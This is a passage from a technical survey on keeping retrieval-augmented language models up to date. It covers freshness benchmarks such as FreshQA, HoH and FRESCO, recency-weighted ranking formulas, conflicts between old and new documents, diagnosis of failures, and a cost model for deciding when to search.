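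The wording of the questions probably accounts for part of the difference. Lewis and colleagues used one template for all 82 questions, and Atlas was trained on questions of the same form as its test questions. Zhang and Choi used questions in people's own wording. They also included more questions whose answers appear in tables, because those answers change more often. A table may be harder to read correctly than a sentence naming a president.

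The experiments also differ in how strongly old answers compete with new ones. A question about last month's news often has no earlier answer in the index, while the number of seasons of a running television series differs in each year's articles. Liška and colleagues identify this kind of conflict as a problem they did not tackle. In a preliminary check on questions about older news, their FiD model scored 43.5 on questions whose answers might change and 49.4 on those whose answers probably would not.

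StreamingQA put the publication date at the start of every passage and the current date at the start of every question, then trained the retriever, DPR, on these dated texts. For recent questions, this raised the share of questions with the right passage in the top 20 from 43% to 57%. The median gap between the publication dates of the retrieved and correct articles fell from 1,101 days to 41. Zhang and Choi used the standard DPR, without added dates.

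Atlas also had a reader about 100 times the size of DPR's. Since the experiments varied all these things together, they can't show how much each one contributed. Most current systems avoid one of the problems by not training a reader on old questions and answers. The retrieval prompt in *RAG or Learning?* (2026), for instance, tells the model to answer using only the retrieved facts, but this can't help if the retriever misses the new document.

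### Live search and FreshQA

With live web search, nobody has to replace the index by hand, because the search engine keeps its own index up to date. Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2023), in *FreshLLMs*, introduced a benchmark for this setting, FreshQA, and a way of putting search results into a prompt, FreshPrompt. FreshQA began with 600 questions, 500 of them for testing, in four equal groups:

- Never-changing questions have answers that almost never change, such as the breed of dog that Queen Elizabeth II was famous for keeping.
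- Slow-changing questions have answers that typically change over several years, such as the number of models that Tesla sells.
- Fast-changing questions have answers that typically change within a year, such as Brad Pitt's most recent film.
- False-premise questions rest on a mistake, such as asking in which round Novak Djokovic lost at the 2022 Australian Open, where he did not play.

The researchers update FreshQA's reference answers regularly and move questions between groups when necessary. To keep this manageable, they left out questions whose answers are likely to change more than once a week, such as those about share prices or live sports scores.

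FreshPrompt sends the question to Google Search as the user wrote it. It collects the text snippets from the results page, including Google's answer box and related questions, and labels each one with its source and date. It then sorts the snippets from oldest to newest and keeps the last ten for GPT-4, so the newest evidence is closest to the question. Five worked examples at the start of the prompt show the model how to reason from dated snippets to an answer.

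Vu and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 26 April 2023, when its training data ended in 2021. The scores below, in percent, are out of date, but they show how the gain varied between the groups.

| Questions | GPT-4 alone | GPT-4 with FreshPrompt | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never-changing | 64.3 | 94.4 | 30.1 |
| Slow-changing | 4.0 | 77.6 | 73.6 |
| Fast-changing | 12.0 | 59.2 | 47.2 |
| False-premise | 33.9 | 71.0 | 37.1 |
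| All | 28.6 | 75.6 | 47.0 |

These figures come from strict grading, which gives no credit to a response containing any false or outdated claim. A response warning that its information might be old counted as correct only if the answer had clearly not changed. GPT-4 often gave such warnings, which may be why it scored only 4.0% on slow-changing questions while the older GPT-3.5 scored 15.2%. Under relaxed grading, which considers only the main answer, GPT-4's score rose from 46.4% to 77.8%, so about a third of the strict gain came from removing warnings, refusals and errors in side remarks.

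Search improved the never-changing answers by 30 points, even though those answers could not have gone out of date. It evidently supplied facts that GPT-4 had never learned or could not recall, as well as newer ones. A system that decides when to search therefore needs to consider more than whether a question needs recent information.

Fast-changing questions remained the hardest even with search. GPT-4's accuracy on them rose from 40.0% with one snippet to 56.0% with five and 60.8% with fifteen. The order of the snippets mattered less. Across all questions, accuracy was 74.8% with the newest snippets last and 72.4% with a random order. Google's answer box or top snippet, taken alone as the answer, was correct for only 39.6% of questions, so the model itself also contributed a good deal.

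### Scores from 2026

Recent models do better on FreshQA without search than GPT-4 did in 2023. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models closed-book on 418 questions from the benchmark's April 2026 version. The models averaged 54.7%, and the best, Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored 69.5%. A high score does not prove that a model is up to date, because the answers to 147 of the questions never change and some others change back to an earlier answer. As Vu and colleagues point out, *Succession* won the Emmy for best drama in 2020 and was again the latest winner when they wrote, so a model with data from 2021 could name it correctly by accident.

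Search still improves accuracy a lot. *Decoupling Search from Reasoning* (Aboah Boateng, MacDonald and colleagues, 2026) made five models from 2024 and 2025 search for every FreshQA question. With relaxed grading, their average accuracy rose from 56.4% to 72.6%. Claude Sonnet 4 gained the most, going from 52.6% to 75.2%.

On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that does not focus on recent events, the same study found that the average rose from 30.8% to 87.7%, a gain more than three times as large. As with FreshQA's never-changing questions, how much a search helps depends on what the model doesn't know, whether or not the fact has changed.

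The choice of search engine mattered more for current facts. Replacing the models' built-in search with the two outside services in the main comparison lowered the FreshQA average to 67–68%, but on SimpleQA the better of the two came within two points of built-in search. Aboah Boateng and colleagues suggest that the built-in services may have fresher or better indexes.

Few recent papers report separate scores for each rate of change, but *Search From the Start* (2026) does so for small models trained to search from the beginning. The table compares one such model with an ordinary closed-book model on the April 2026 version of FreshQA. Both models have 1.4 billion parameters.

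| Questions | Ordinary model, no search | Search-trained model, with search |
|---|---|---|
| Never-changing | 17.6% | 42.6% |
| Slow-changing | 6.1% | 22.2% |
| Fast-changing | 5.3% | 9.1% |

The gain on fast-changing questions is within the margin of error. GPT-4 had gained 47 points on such questions, so access to current pages does not seem to be enough if the model reading them is weak. Much stronger models do benefit. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026), search raised GPT-5.4's score from 69.4% to 85.7% on 49 multi-step questions about fast-changing facts from FreshQA.

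Questions about the day's news depend more heavily on search. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested commercial chatbots on questions about US and Canadian news over 14 days. The chatbots answered 89–97% correctly with web search and about 57% without it, though some of the correct answers without search may have been lucky guesses. On *LiveNewsBench* (2026), another set of fresh news questions, turning search off lowered the models' scores by 17 to 74.5 points. Even with search on, the models it covers are far from solving the benchmark, and Gemini 3 Pro scored only 60.5% on its human-checked questions.

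None of these studies includes GPT-6 or Claude Fable 5, so the strongest models of late 2026 may do better.

Replacing the documents works because the model follows them, but this also makes it repeat their errors. Yang and colleagues rewrote search results to give a wrong answer that had once been correct or was easy to confuse with the right one. For example, they named the former chancellor Olaf Scholz in results for a question about who the German chancellor is. The 14 models repeated the planted answer in 68.0% of cases on average, and in 56.4% of cases where they had answered correctly without searching. They repeated it most often on questions whose answers change quickly, where they were least likely to know the correct answer. In a smaller test, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 each repeated the planted answer about half the time.

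## Why a retrieved answer can still be outdated

Suppose a system searches for the finance minister in mid-September and still answers "Silva". The July report of her resignation may be missing from the index, or the retriever may have ranked older pages above it. If the report did reach the model, the model may have answered from its weights anyway or relied on an older document in the same prompt. These failures all produce the same wrong name but need different fixes, so it makes sense to check for them in the order they can occur.

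### The index is older than the fact

Search engines and company document stores copy pages at intervals, and a change to a page stays invisible to the system until the next copy. How much this matters depends on how often the page changes. Suppose that a page changes at random times, λ times a day on average, and that the system copies it every T days. The chance that a copy is still current after t days is e^(−λt). Averaged over the whole interval, the share of time for which the index holds an old version is

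1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT).

If a retrieval system copies pages once a week, its copy is outdated about 0.2% of the time for a page that changes every four years on average, 11% for one that changes every 30 days and 86% for one that changes daily. Copying the daily-changing page every day would reduce that 86% to 37%.

The source page can also be out of date, so even a fresh copy of it can give an outdated answer. *FRESCO* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2026) built a benchmark from dated facts in Wikidata and old versions of Wikipedia articles. The two sites do not always record a change at the same time, so the researchers had to discard cases where the article did not show the newest fact.

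Some indexes are expensive to update, which gives operators a reason to update them less often. Microsoft's GraphRAG, for example, has a language model turn documents into a network of entities and relations and write summaries of its parts. Han, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Meets Temporal Graphs*, built such an index from 384 transcripts of companies' earnings calls from 2020 to 2023 and then added 96 from 2024. The update took GraphRAG about 38 million tokens, against 55 million for the original build, because it rewrites all its summaries. Their own system, TG-RAG, dates every relation and rewrites only the summaries for new periods and for the longer periods that contain them, so the same update took 3.6 million tokens.

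A builder can check for this failure by looking up the new document directly by its title or address. If the document is missing, neither a better query nor a better ranking will find it. Adding the missing documents then fixes the failure and can raise accuracy a lot, as it did in StreamingQA. For figures that change by the minute or second, such as share prices, Hu and colleagues think a system needs a specialised tool instead of general web search.

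### An old page outranks the new one

If the new document is in the index but never reaches the prompt, the query or the ranking is at fault. Ranking by meaning is prone to this error because statements of the same fact from different years mean nearly the same thing. Han, Cheung and colleagues give the example of two sentences stating a company's revenue in 2021 and in 2022, which differ only in the year and the amount and so get very similar vectors.

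Rerankers, the slower models that reorder the retrieved candidates, make the same mistake. Each question in FRESCO asks for the latest state of something, such as a football club's head coach, and comes with one correct passage and fifty wrong ones, all dated. Some of the wrong passages are outdated, and others come from the current article but don't contain the answer. An and colleagues tested 19 rerankers and scored them by mean average precision, which here is 100 times the average of 1 divided by the correct passage's rank. The best reranker scored 66.3 when the question used words such as "most recent" and 58.5 when only the tense implied that the question was about the latest state.

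When rerankers placed a wrong passage above the correct one, the wrong passage was outdated 85–98% of the time. That share partly reflects how many of the fifty passages were outdated. GPT-4o ranked the correct passage in its top five for 98.9% of the explicit questions but scored only 49.5, so it often ranked another passage first. A reader model that receives the top five would therefore get the correct passage along with at least one competing passage.

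Gade and Jetcheva (2024), in *It's About Time*, changed the ranking formula itself. Their system, TempRALM, adds a recency score to the relevance score s that Atlas already computes. For a question asked at time t_q and a passage dated t_d, the recency score is

τ = α / (t_q − t_d),

where α is a constant. Because the two scores have different ranges, TempRALM rescales the recency score to match the relevance score:

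τ′ = σ_s × (τ − μ_τ) / σ_τ + μ_s.

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each score over all pairs of questions and passages. The combined score is s + τ′, or minus infinity if the passage is dated later than the question. TempRALM fetches extra passages, scores them this way and passes the best ones to the reader.

The next table shows the formula applied to the earlier finance minister example, with the question asked on 15 September 2026. The assumed values are an α of 1, a mean of 0.005 and standard deviation of 0.01 for recency scores, and a mean of 78 and standard deviation of 1 for relevance scores.

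| Passage | Age in days | Relevance s | Recency τ | Rescaled τ′ | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile, 15 September 2024 | 730 | 80.4 | 0.0014 | 77.64 | 158.04 |
| News report, 20 July 2026 | 57 | 80.0 | 0.0175 | 79.25 | 159.25 |

The news report now scores 1.2 higher than the other document instead of 0.4 lower. In the RAG formula, its weight would rise from 0.40 to 0.77, above the 0.66 it needed, and "Costa" would have a probability of 0.54, compared with 0.40 for "Silva".

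The published formula has three weaknesses. Gade and Jetcheva introduce α to control how much recency counts, but the rescaling cancels it because α multiplies τ, its mean and its standard deviation equally. A passage dated at the exact moment of the question would cause a division by zero. The score also drops by half between the first and second day but hardly at all between the first and second year, so it barely distinguishes a 2023 page from a 2024 one.

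Gade and Jetcheva tested TempRALM on 50,000 passages about Grand Slam tennis matches from 1978 to 2019. They asked each question about 2019 matches twice, once dated 2019 and once dated 2020. With 64 training examples, Atlas's exact-match score fell from 74.7% to 40.9% when the year changed, apparently because it had been matching the year in the question to the year in the passage. TempRALM's fell from 75.8% to 68.4%. But every question was about the latest match, so a preference for recent passages could only help.

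A more common choice than TempRALM's reciprocal is exponential decay, in which the recency score halves each time a fixed period, the half-life h, goes by. *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG* (2025) uses

score = 0.7 × similarity + 0.3 × 0.5^(age/h),

with a default half-life of 14 days. Similarity here is the cosine between two vectors, which is at most 1. The right half-life depends on the fact, as the same two pages about the minister show. The last column gives the lead in similarity that the old profile would need in order to outrank the news report.

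| Half-life | Recency of the report | Recency of the profile | Lead the profile would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| 30 days | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| 1 year | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| 10 years | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.05 |

A recency score with a 14-day half-life treats both pages as old, and one with a ten-year half-life treats both as new. For a post whose holder changes every few years, a half-life between the two works best. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) therefore lets different kinds of fact age at different rates. In its medical example, a patient's old and new cancer treatments match the question equally well, and only the recency score ranks the new one first.

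Some systems multiply similarity by recency instead of adding them. *Time-Decayed Vector Search in the Rhythm of TANGO* (2026) notes that this discounts old pages more heavily and suits questions that need fresh evidence. It also makes mistakes more harmful. With a 30-day half-life, a news report with a similarity of 0.8 would score 0.21 after 57 days, which is lower than the score of a page published today with a similarity of 0.3.

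A ranking formula can promote only pages that are already among the candidates. *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG* found that, in varied collections, the newest relevant page often ranks too low on similarity to enter a small candidate pool. A builder can test for this by fetching several hundred candidates and checking where the new page ranks. If it is far down the list, a larger pool or a second search restricted to recent dates may be enough.

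### When favouring recent pages backfires

An and colleagues also applied TempRALM's scoring to questions whose answers do not change. The figures are again mean average precision.

| Method | Changing facts | Stable facts |
|---|---|---|
| Reranker alone | 62.4 | 60.9 |
| TempRALM's scoring | 77.8 | 40.3 |
| Reranker with further training | 76.3 | 61.5 |
| Reranker with an optimised instruction | 77.7 | 61.0 |

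TempRALM gained 15 points on changing facts and lost 21 on stable ones, because it favours recent pages even when the question doesn't call for them. The last two methods avoided that loss by having the model determine from the question whether dates matter. The researchers found the optimised instruction by searching for wordings that did well on both kinds of question, which requires no change to the model's weights.

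Ranking documents lower because of their age can remove current answers from the results as well as outdated ones. In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) built a search engine that holds both current and earlier versions of Wikipedia articles. When they ranked older documents lower, the share of questions with an outdated document in the top five fell from 88% to 50%, but the share with a document containing the current answer also fell, from 87% to 70%. Newer pages on related subjects may have displaced older documents that were still correct.

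A recency bonus most directly affects answers to historical questions. If someone asks who was finance minister in 2024, the bonus ranks the 2026 report above the 2024 profile. One solution is to measure age from the date in the question and exclude later documents. That corrects the profile's ranking but would also exclude a good history of the ministry written in 2026.

Another solution is to train the retriever on dated questions, but this can make it worse at undated ones. Han, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Information Retrieval via Time-Specifier Model Merging*, trained a retriever on questions with phrases such as "in 2015" or "between 2010 and 2012". The share of questions with the right passage in the top 20 rose from 64% to 71% for dated questions, but fell from 53% to 23% on Natural Questions, where most questions are undated. The researchers then trained a separate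 retriever for each type of phrase and averaged their weights, which largely prevented the loss.

All of these methods depend on accurate dates. Site owners often fix a typo or change the layout, which resets the "last updated" date without updating any facts. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, tested whether a date alone can change how language models rerank passages. They had seven models rank 100 passages for each question, then added false dates to the passages and had the models rank them again. They dated the last-ranked passage 1 January 2025 and each of the others one year earlier than the passage below it, so the top one appeared to be from 1926.

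Every model ranked passages with newer dates higher. Passages moved by an average of 1.8 to 5.3 places, depending on the model and question set, and one moved by 95. In a separate test, models chose between two equally relevant passages. Adding an old date to the preferred passage and a new date to the other reversed up to 25% of choices.

This seems to contradict FRESCO, in which rerankers favoured outdated passages. But Fang and colleagues changed only the date of each passage, not its text, whereas FRESCO's older passages often had more detail on the subject. A newer date can make a reranker prefer a passage, but often not by enough to outweigh the greater detail in an older one.

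A builder can guard against false dates by comparing each new copy of a page with the stored one and keeping the earlier date if no fact has changed. When Ouyang and colleagues built their benchmark, they trained a small model to identify factual changes, and it did so with 96.8% accuracy.

### The model answers from memory

Even with the right document in its prompt, a model can answer from its weights. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) tested this by replacing the answer to a question in a passage with another name of the same kind, then asking the question again. A model that gave the original name could not have read it in the passage. The models of the time sometimes gave the original name, and the researchers reduced the problem by including altered passages in training.

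The evidence since then is mixed. The best-performing readers in Chen and colleagues' 2022 study relied mostly on the passages. But Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteeing Knowledge Integration with Joint Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, report that 67.3% of answers in a preliminary test on 500 questions failed to integrate the documents properly. That figure combines answers that ignored the documents with answers that merely inserted the facts clumsily, so it does not show how often the model answered from memory instead of the documents.

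One proposed remedy, GuarantRAG, uses two answers. The model writes a closed-book answer from its weights alone. A copy of the model, trained on pairs of responses to prefer the documents' content over the closed-book answer, writes a document-based answer. The system then writes a final answer that follows the structure of the closed-book one. At each token, it finds the most relevant piece of the document-based answer and adds a vector representing that piece to the model's internal state, which makes the facts in the documents more likely to appear.

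Qwen3-8B scored 59.8 on Natural Questions without retrieval, 63.4 with ordinary RAG and 76.4 with GuarantRAG. None of the five benchmarks in the study focuses on outdated facts. GuarantRAG's training is also based on the assumption that the documents are right, so if the retriever returns the 2024 profile, the method could make the model more likely to answer "Silva".

Current models also often follow a bad document when they already know the answer, so telling them always to trust their documents would not fix the problem. *SealQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) includes 254 questions for which a web search returns conflicting or unhelpful pages. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, answered 22.4% of them correctly without search and 11.0% with search results in its prompt. The decline was steepest on questions whose answers never change, from 32.9% to 15.2%.

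A builder can check whether the model's memory caused the outdated answer by asking the question again with only the correct document in the prompt. If the model now answers correctly, the other documents probably caused the error. If it still gives the answer it gives without any documents, the builder can replace the name in the document with an invented one to see whether the model is using the document at all.

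### Old and new documents disagree

HoH measures how much one outdated passage harms a model's answers when the current passage is also present. To build it, Ouyang and colleagues compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from June to November 2024 and picked out sentences in which a fact had changed. A language model turned each change into a question with a current and an outdated answer, producing 96,124 questions, of which the tests used 10,000. The prompt included the current date, the date of each passage, and an instruction to prioritise the most current information.

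The table compares two prompts, each with three passages. Both include the current passage and one that is on topic but does not answer the question. The third passage is another on-topic passage that does not answer the question in one prompt, and an outdated passage in the other. The figures are percentages of questions, and the remaining answers expressed uncertainty.

| Model | Correct, no outdated passage | Correct, one outdated passage | Wrong, no outdated passage | Wrong, one outdated passage |
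|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.0 | 81.1 | 4.3 | 14.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.4 | 66.9 | 4.9 | 18.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77.2 | 54.5 | 4.1 | 19.9 |

One outdated passage lowered accuracy by between 12 and 23 points, despite the dates and the instruction to prefer current information. The number of passages does not explain the drop, since raising the number of merely unhelpful passages from two to six lowered the largest model's accuracy by less than half a point.

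Reordering the passages improved accuracy, but the best order depended on the model. Given one current and one outdated passage, Llama 3.1 70B answered 90.1% of questions correctly when the current passage came first and 75.1% when it came last. Qwen 2.5 7B answered 42.1% correctly with the current passage first and 70.0% with it last. FreshPrompt's rule of putting the newest evidence last may therefore not suit other models, so a builder has to test the order on the model in use.

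These models date from 2024, and the outdated passages were all earlier versions of the same articles, which makes them unusually similar to the current ones. SealQA covers a wider range of conflicts and tested somewhat newer models. GPT-5 answered 63.8% of its 254 questions correctly with search and 37.8% without. On the 111 hardest, it scored 43.2% with search and 15.3% without. Low scores were expected on those 111, because Pham and colleagues had chosen them for being questions that several earlier models failed in every one of 10 to 15 attempts. Scores were also lower when answers changed quickly. With search, OpenAI's o3 scored 36.9% on questions whose answers change slowly and 17.2% on those whose answers change fast.

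### Tracing each failure to its cause

A benchmark score does not show whether a wrong answer came from the search or from the model's reasoning. Hu and colleagues developed TREK, which runs two tests on each wrong answer to tell these causes apart. They collected 144 questions about fast-changing facts: the 49 from FreshQA described earlier, 31 from a benchmark called InfoDeepSeek and 64 from SealQA. GPT-5.4 was the most accurate model, answering 48.6% correctly without search and 70.1% with it.

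TREK's retrieval test checks whether the search found the gold evidence, the pages that the benchmark lists as supporting the right answer. If the search returned other pages, a language model checks whether they contain the same facts. If they do not, the model checks the search queries. Queries for the wrong person, date or fact count as a pre-retrieval failure. If the queries were reasonable, TREK records a retrieval failure, which could mean that the index lacked the page or that other pages outranked it.

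The other test runs the question again with only the gold evidence. If the model still fails, TREK records an interpretation failure, such as misreading a table. If it succeeds, TREK runs the question a third time with everything the original search returned, plus any missing gold pages. A wrong answer on this run counts as distraction, since the model could answer from the gold evidence alone.

Because the tests are independent, a wrong answer can fail both. Two people checked TREK's labels for 94 wrong answers. Their agreement with the labels was 0.930 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The few disagreements arose when TREK recorded a retrieval failure even though another page in the results contained the needed facts.

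In most of the failures that the researchers reviewed, the model had the evidence it needed and still gave the wrong answer. For GPT-5.4, 88.9% of the failures involved a problem after retrieval, and 27.8% involved the queries or the search. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 100% and 23.1%. The main problem was distraction by conflicting pages, although interpretation failures were more common on harder questions.

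These results may not generalise far. Judging by the percentages and significance tests, there were only 18 failures for GPT-5.4 and 26 for Gemini. Almost half of the 144 questions also come from SealQA, which was designed to provoke conflicting search results, so distraction is probably more common here than in everyday use.

The result also depends on a good search service. GPT-5.4 scored 70.1% with OpenAI's own web search but 36.1–43.1% with three others, below its closed-book score. For developers using a weaker search service, retrieval may well still be the bottleneck. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models than those in the study.

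A benchmark's reference answers can also go out of date. When Hu and colleagues checked the answers marked wrong by hand, they traced some of them to errors in the benchmark. In 76% of those cases, the correct answer had changed since it was recorded. Builders who run this kind of test should therefore check the reference answers first.

### Why outdated pages alone make an easy test

In HoH, and in the part of SealQA that supplies a fixed set of documents, nearly all the misleading pages are older than the correct one. A model could therefore do well by always choosing the newest page, without working out which page answers the question. On the real web, the newest page may answer a slightly different question. For example, if the question is which audio engineer has won the most Album of the Year awards, a 2026 page that is newer than the correct one might name Taylor Swift as the artist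 with the most wins.

Hu and colleagues measured the effect of such pages by giving models fixed sets of documents that always included the gold evidence. The misleading pages were outdated, addressed a slightly different question, had been republished with a new date, or were fabricated by changing names and figures in a correct page. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Misleading pages in the prompt | GPT-5.4 mini | Qwen3.8-27B |
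|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8 | 70.1 |
| Outdated | 64.6 | 63.9 |
| Outdated and slightly off the question | 55.6 | 61.8 |
| Those two, plus republished and fabricated, with web addresses shown | 43.1 | 43.1 |
| The same, with web addresses hidden | 34.0 | 34.7 |

Outdated pages alone lowered GPT-5.4 mini's score by about 6 points, but the full mixture lowered it by up to 37. The number of pages was similar throughout, and changing the number of outdated pages or the position of the gold evidence made no significant difference. The models missed about 30% of the questions even when given only the gold evidence, though some of those misses must come from errors in the reference answers.

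The fabricated and republished pages had obviously suspicious web addresses, such as "definitely-not-fake.info", and hiding these lowered the models' accuracy by about nine points. Both models seem to have relied on dates and addresses more than on comparing what the pages said. Swapping the dates of the correct and outdated pages, with the text unchanged, lowered accuracy by 7.3 points, and swapping the addresses of the correct and false pages lowered it by 23.6.

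Hu and colleagues tried three remedies. Reranking the pages by relevance and date mostly lowered accuracy. Extracting a candidate answer, date and source from each page and comparing them also mostly lowered it, though accuracy rose by about one point in a few cases. Having a reasoning model filter the pages for relevance and reliability before answering worked better against false pages. It raised GPT-5.4 mini's accuracy from 43.1% to 57.6% with addresses shown and from 34.0% to 43.1% without them. But when the misleading pages were only outdated or slightly off the question, filtering lowered accuracy from 55.6% to 52.8%. The filter is therefore more useful for systems that search the open web than for those that index only trusted documents, which might do better without it.

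## When a search is worth its cost

Whether to search when answering a question depends on how reliable the model's memory is, how reliable a search would be, and what the search would cost.

### Comparing memory with a search

A question needs retrieval if a search would raise the chance of a correct answer by more than it costs. The system should search if

r − k(1 − s) > c,

where

- r is the chance of a correct answer with a search,
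- k is the chance that the model's memory was right at its training cutoff,
- s is the chance that the answer has changed since then, and
- c is the cost of the search, in units of one correct answer.

The chance that the model's memory is still right is k(1 − s). Setting c to 0.02 means the operator is willing to run 50 searches to gain one more correct answer. A system can estimate k from the model's own confidence, and s from how quickly answers of that kind tend to change.

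The simplest estimate of s assumes that changes come at random and at a constant rate, with a mean time T between them. If the model's memory has age a, then

s = 1 − e^(−a/T).

Suppose finance ministers change every four years on average, k is 0.95, r is 0.92 and c is 0.02. Six months after the cutoff, the chance that the model's memory is right is 0.95 × e^(−0.5/4), or 0.838. A search would raise the chance of a correct answer by 0.082, about four times c, so the system should search.

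Setting the gain equal to the cost gives the age at which searching starts to pay:

a = T × ln(k / (r − c)) = 4 × ln(0.95 / 0.90) ≈ 0.22 years, or about 2.6 months.

The next table applies the rule to other facts, using invented values. The capital city has a k of 0.99 and an r of 0.98 because models and web pages both get capitals right more often.

| Fact | Mean time between changes | Memory right after 6 months | Gain from searching | Searching pays after |
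|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange rate | 1 day | 0.00 | 0.92 | 1.3 hours |
| Club's head coach | 2 years | 0.74 | 0.18 | 1.3 months |
| Finance minister | 4 years | 0.84 | 0.08 | 2.6 months |
| Capital city | 300 years | 0.99 | −0.01 | 9 years |

Searching for the capital would slightly lower accuracy, and it would not become worthwhile until long after most operators had replaced the model.

*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) uses a similar rule, which is to search if the chance of a correct answer after a search, multiplied by a discount between 0 and 1, is at least the chance of a correct answer without one. The rule has no separate term for change, so the estimate of accuracy without a search would have to allow for it.

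A constant rate suits resignations better than scheduled elections. Suppose a president serves exactly one four-year term. For a cutoff at a random point in the term, the chance of a handover within six months is 12.5%, close to the 11.8% that the formula gives. But for any particular cutoff, the chance is either 0 or 1. If the cutoff falls a week before a handover, the old name is certainly wrong a month later, yet the formula gives only a 2% chance of a change. If the cutoff falls just after a handover, a system using the formula starts searching after 2.6 months, although the answer will not change for nearly four years. A system can avoid both errors by using the election calendar.

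### The same question with another model or on another day

Because the rule includes k and a, a question can need a search with one model and not with another. On 10 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra's knowledge of the finance minister was 133 days old, and Claude Fable 5.1's, counted from the end of June, was 72 days old. With the values above, a search would gain 0.053 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.016 for Fable 5.1. Only GPT-6 Astra's gain exceeds the cost of 0.02, but a week later Fable 5.1 should search too. A dataset that labels the question "no search needed" is therefore right only for certain models and dates.

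The rule also allows some wrong answers, because it is based on the average result over many similar questions. On 15 September, for example, Fable 5.1 would still answer from memory and name Silva, who resigned in July. An operator who considers such an error too serious should assign a higher value to correct answers, which lowers c.

A stronger model may need fewer searches, or a better search service. In Hu and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 scored lower with each of three outside search services than it did closed-book. The same services raised the score of Qwen3.8-27B, a weaker model, from 16.7% to between 31.9% and 47.2%.

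### Prices and delays

Anthropic's *Web search tool* documentation lists a price of $10 per 1,000 searches. The operator also pays for the search results as input tokens, and again in each later turn of the conversation. A question about a single fact typically takes one to three searches. Anthropic's sample response, which involves one search, uses 6,039 input tokens and 931 output tokens.

Google charges $14 per 1,000 searches for its Gemini 3 models, after 5,000 free ones a month. For one of these models, it lists an input price of $0.75 per million tokens until the end of 2026. A search that adds 6,000 tokens therefore costs about 1.4 cents in fees and 0.5 cents in tokens, or about two cents in total. At that price, a c of 0.02 means that a correct answer is worth one dollar.

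Searches for hard questions cost more because the model reads many more pages. Hu and colleagues reported token costs for their 144 questions. The last column of this table shows the extra cost per extra correct answer, excluding search fees.

| Model, at high reasoning effort | Accuracy without and with search | Token cost without and with search | Extra token cost per additional correct answer |
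|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 35.4%, 58.3% | $1.30, $2.00 | $0.02 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.6%, 70.1% | $5.70, $11.80 | $0.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.0%, 51.4% | $4.30, $23.50 | $0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.4%, 49.3% | $6.00, $41.40 | $1.07 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.0%, 64.6% | $4.90, $70.60 | $1.49 |

Much of the difference comes from how much input the models process. Gemini 3.1 Pro processed about 213,000 input tokens per question, and GPT-5.4 about 41,000. Search also raised accuracy more cheaply than extra reasoning did. GPT-5.4 scored 44.4% for $2.00 in tokens with search but without high reasoning effort, compared with 48.6% for $5.70 with high effort but no search.

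Searching also makes users wait. Anthropic notes that the output pauses while a search runs but does not say for how long, so operators need to measure the delay on their own service. If they value the wait at one cent per question, c rises from 0.02 to 0.03 in the minister example, and searching becomes worthwhile after 3.1 months instead of 2.6.

The search's accuracy matters more than these costs. In that example, even a free search would not be worthwhile during the first six weeks, because r is lower than k. Raising r from 0.92 to 0.96 at the original cost would make searching worthwhile after 15 days.

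### Harm to answers the model already knew

For small models, r can be below k even when nothing has changed since the cutoff. Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, tested four open models with 360 million to 7 billion parameters on questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, which requires combining several facts. Pandey first asked each model the questions without retrieved text, and counted those it answered correctly as known to that model and the rest as unknown.

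The models then answered again with passages in the prompt. Ordinary retrieval used a vector search like DPR's, while perfect retrieval always put a passage containing the answer first. The table gives exact-match scores in percent for the 7-billion-parameter model. The right-hand column is the average of the two groups, weighted by size, and the last row gives the scores for perfect decisions about when to retrieve.

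| Policy | Known questions (18.5%) | Unknown questions (81.5%) | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrieve | 100.0 | 0.0 | 18.5 |
| Always retrieve, ordinary retrieval | 48.8 | 8.0 | 15.5 |
| Always retrieve, perfect retrieval | 58.4 | 14.6 | 22.7 |
| Ordinary retrieval for unknown questions only | 100.0 | 8.0 | 25.0 |

Ordinary retrieval gained 8.0 points on the unknown questions and lost 51.2 on the known ones. The net change was

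0.815 × 8.0 − 0.185 × 51.2 ≈ −3.0 points,

so retrieval would not have been worth using even if it were free. For this model, knowing when to retrieve would have helped more than a perfect retriever.

The test makes retrieval look worse than it would in practice. The index held only about 2% of English Wikipedia, and ordinary retrieval put the answer in the top five passages for 16.3% of questions. Exact-match scoring also counted correct but wordy answers as wrong. With more lenient scoring, the 7-billion-parameter model's score on unknown questions with perfect retrieval would rise from 14.6% to about 21%.

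The instruction in the prompt does not seem to explain why retrieval lowered the model's score. When Pandey told the 3-billion-parameter model to use the passages only if they helped, it scored 12.5% on 200 questions, compared with 12.0% under the usual instruction to answer from the passages and 19.5% without retrieval.

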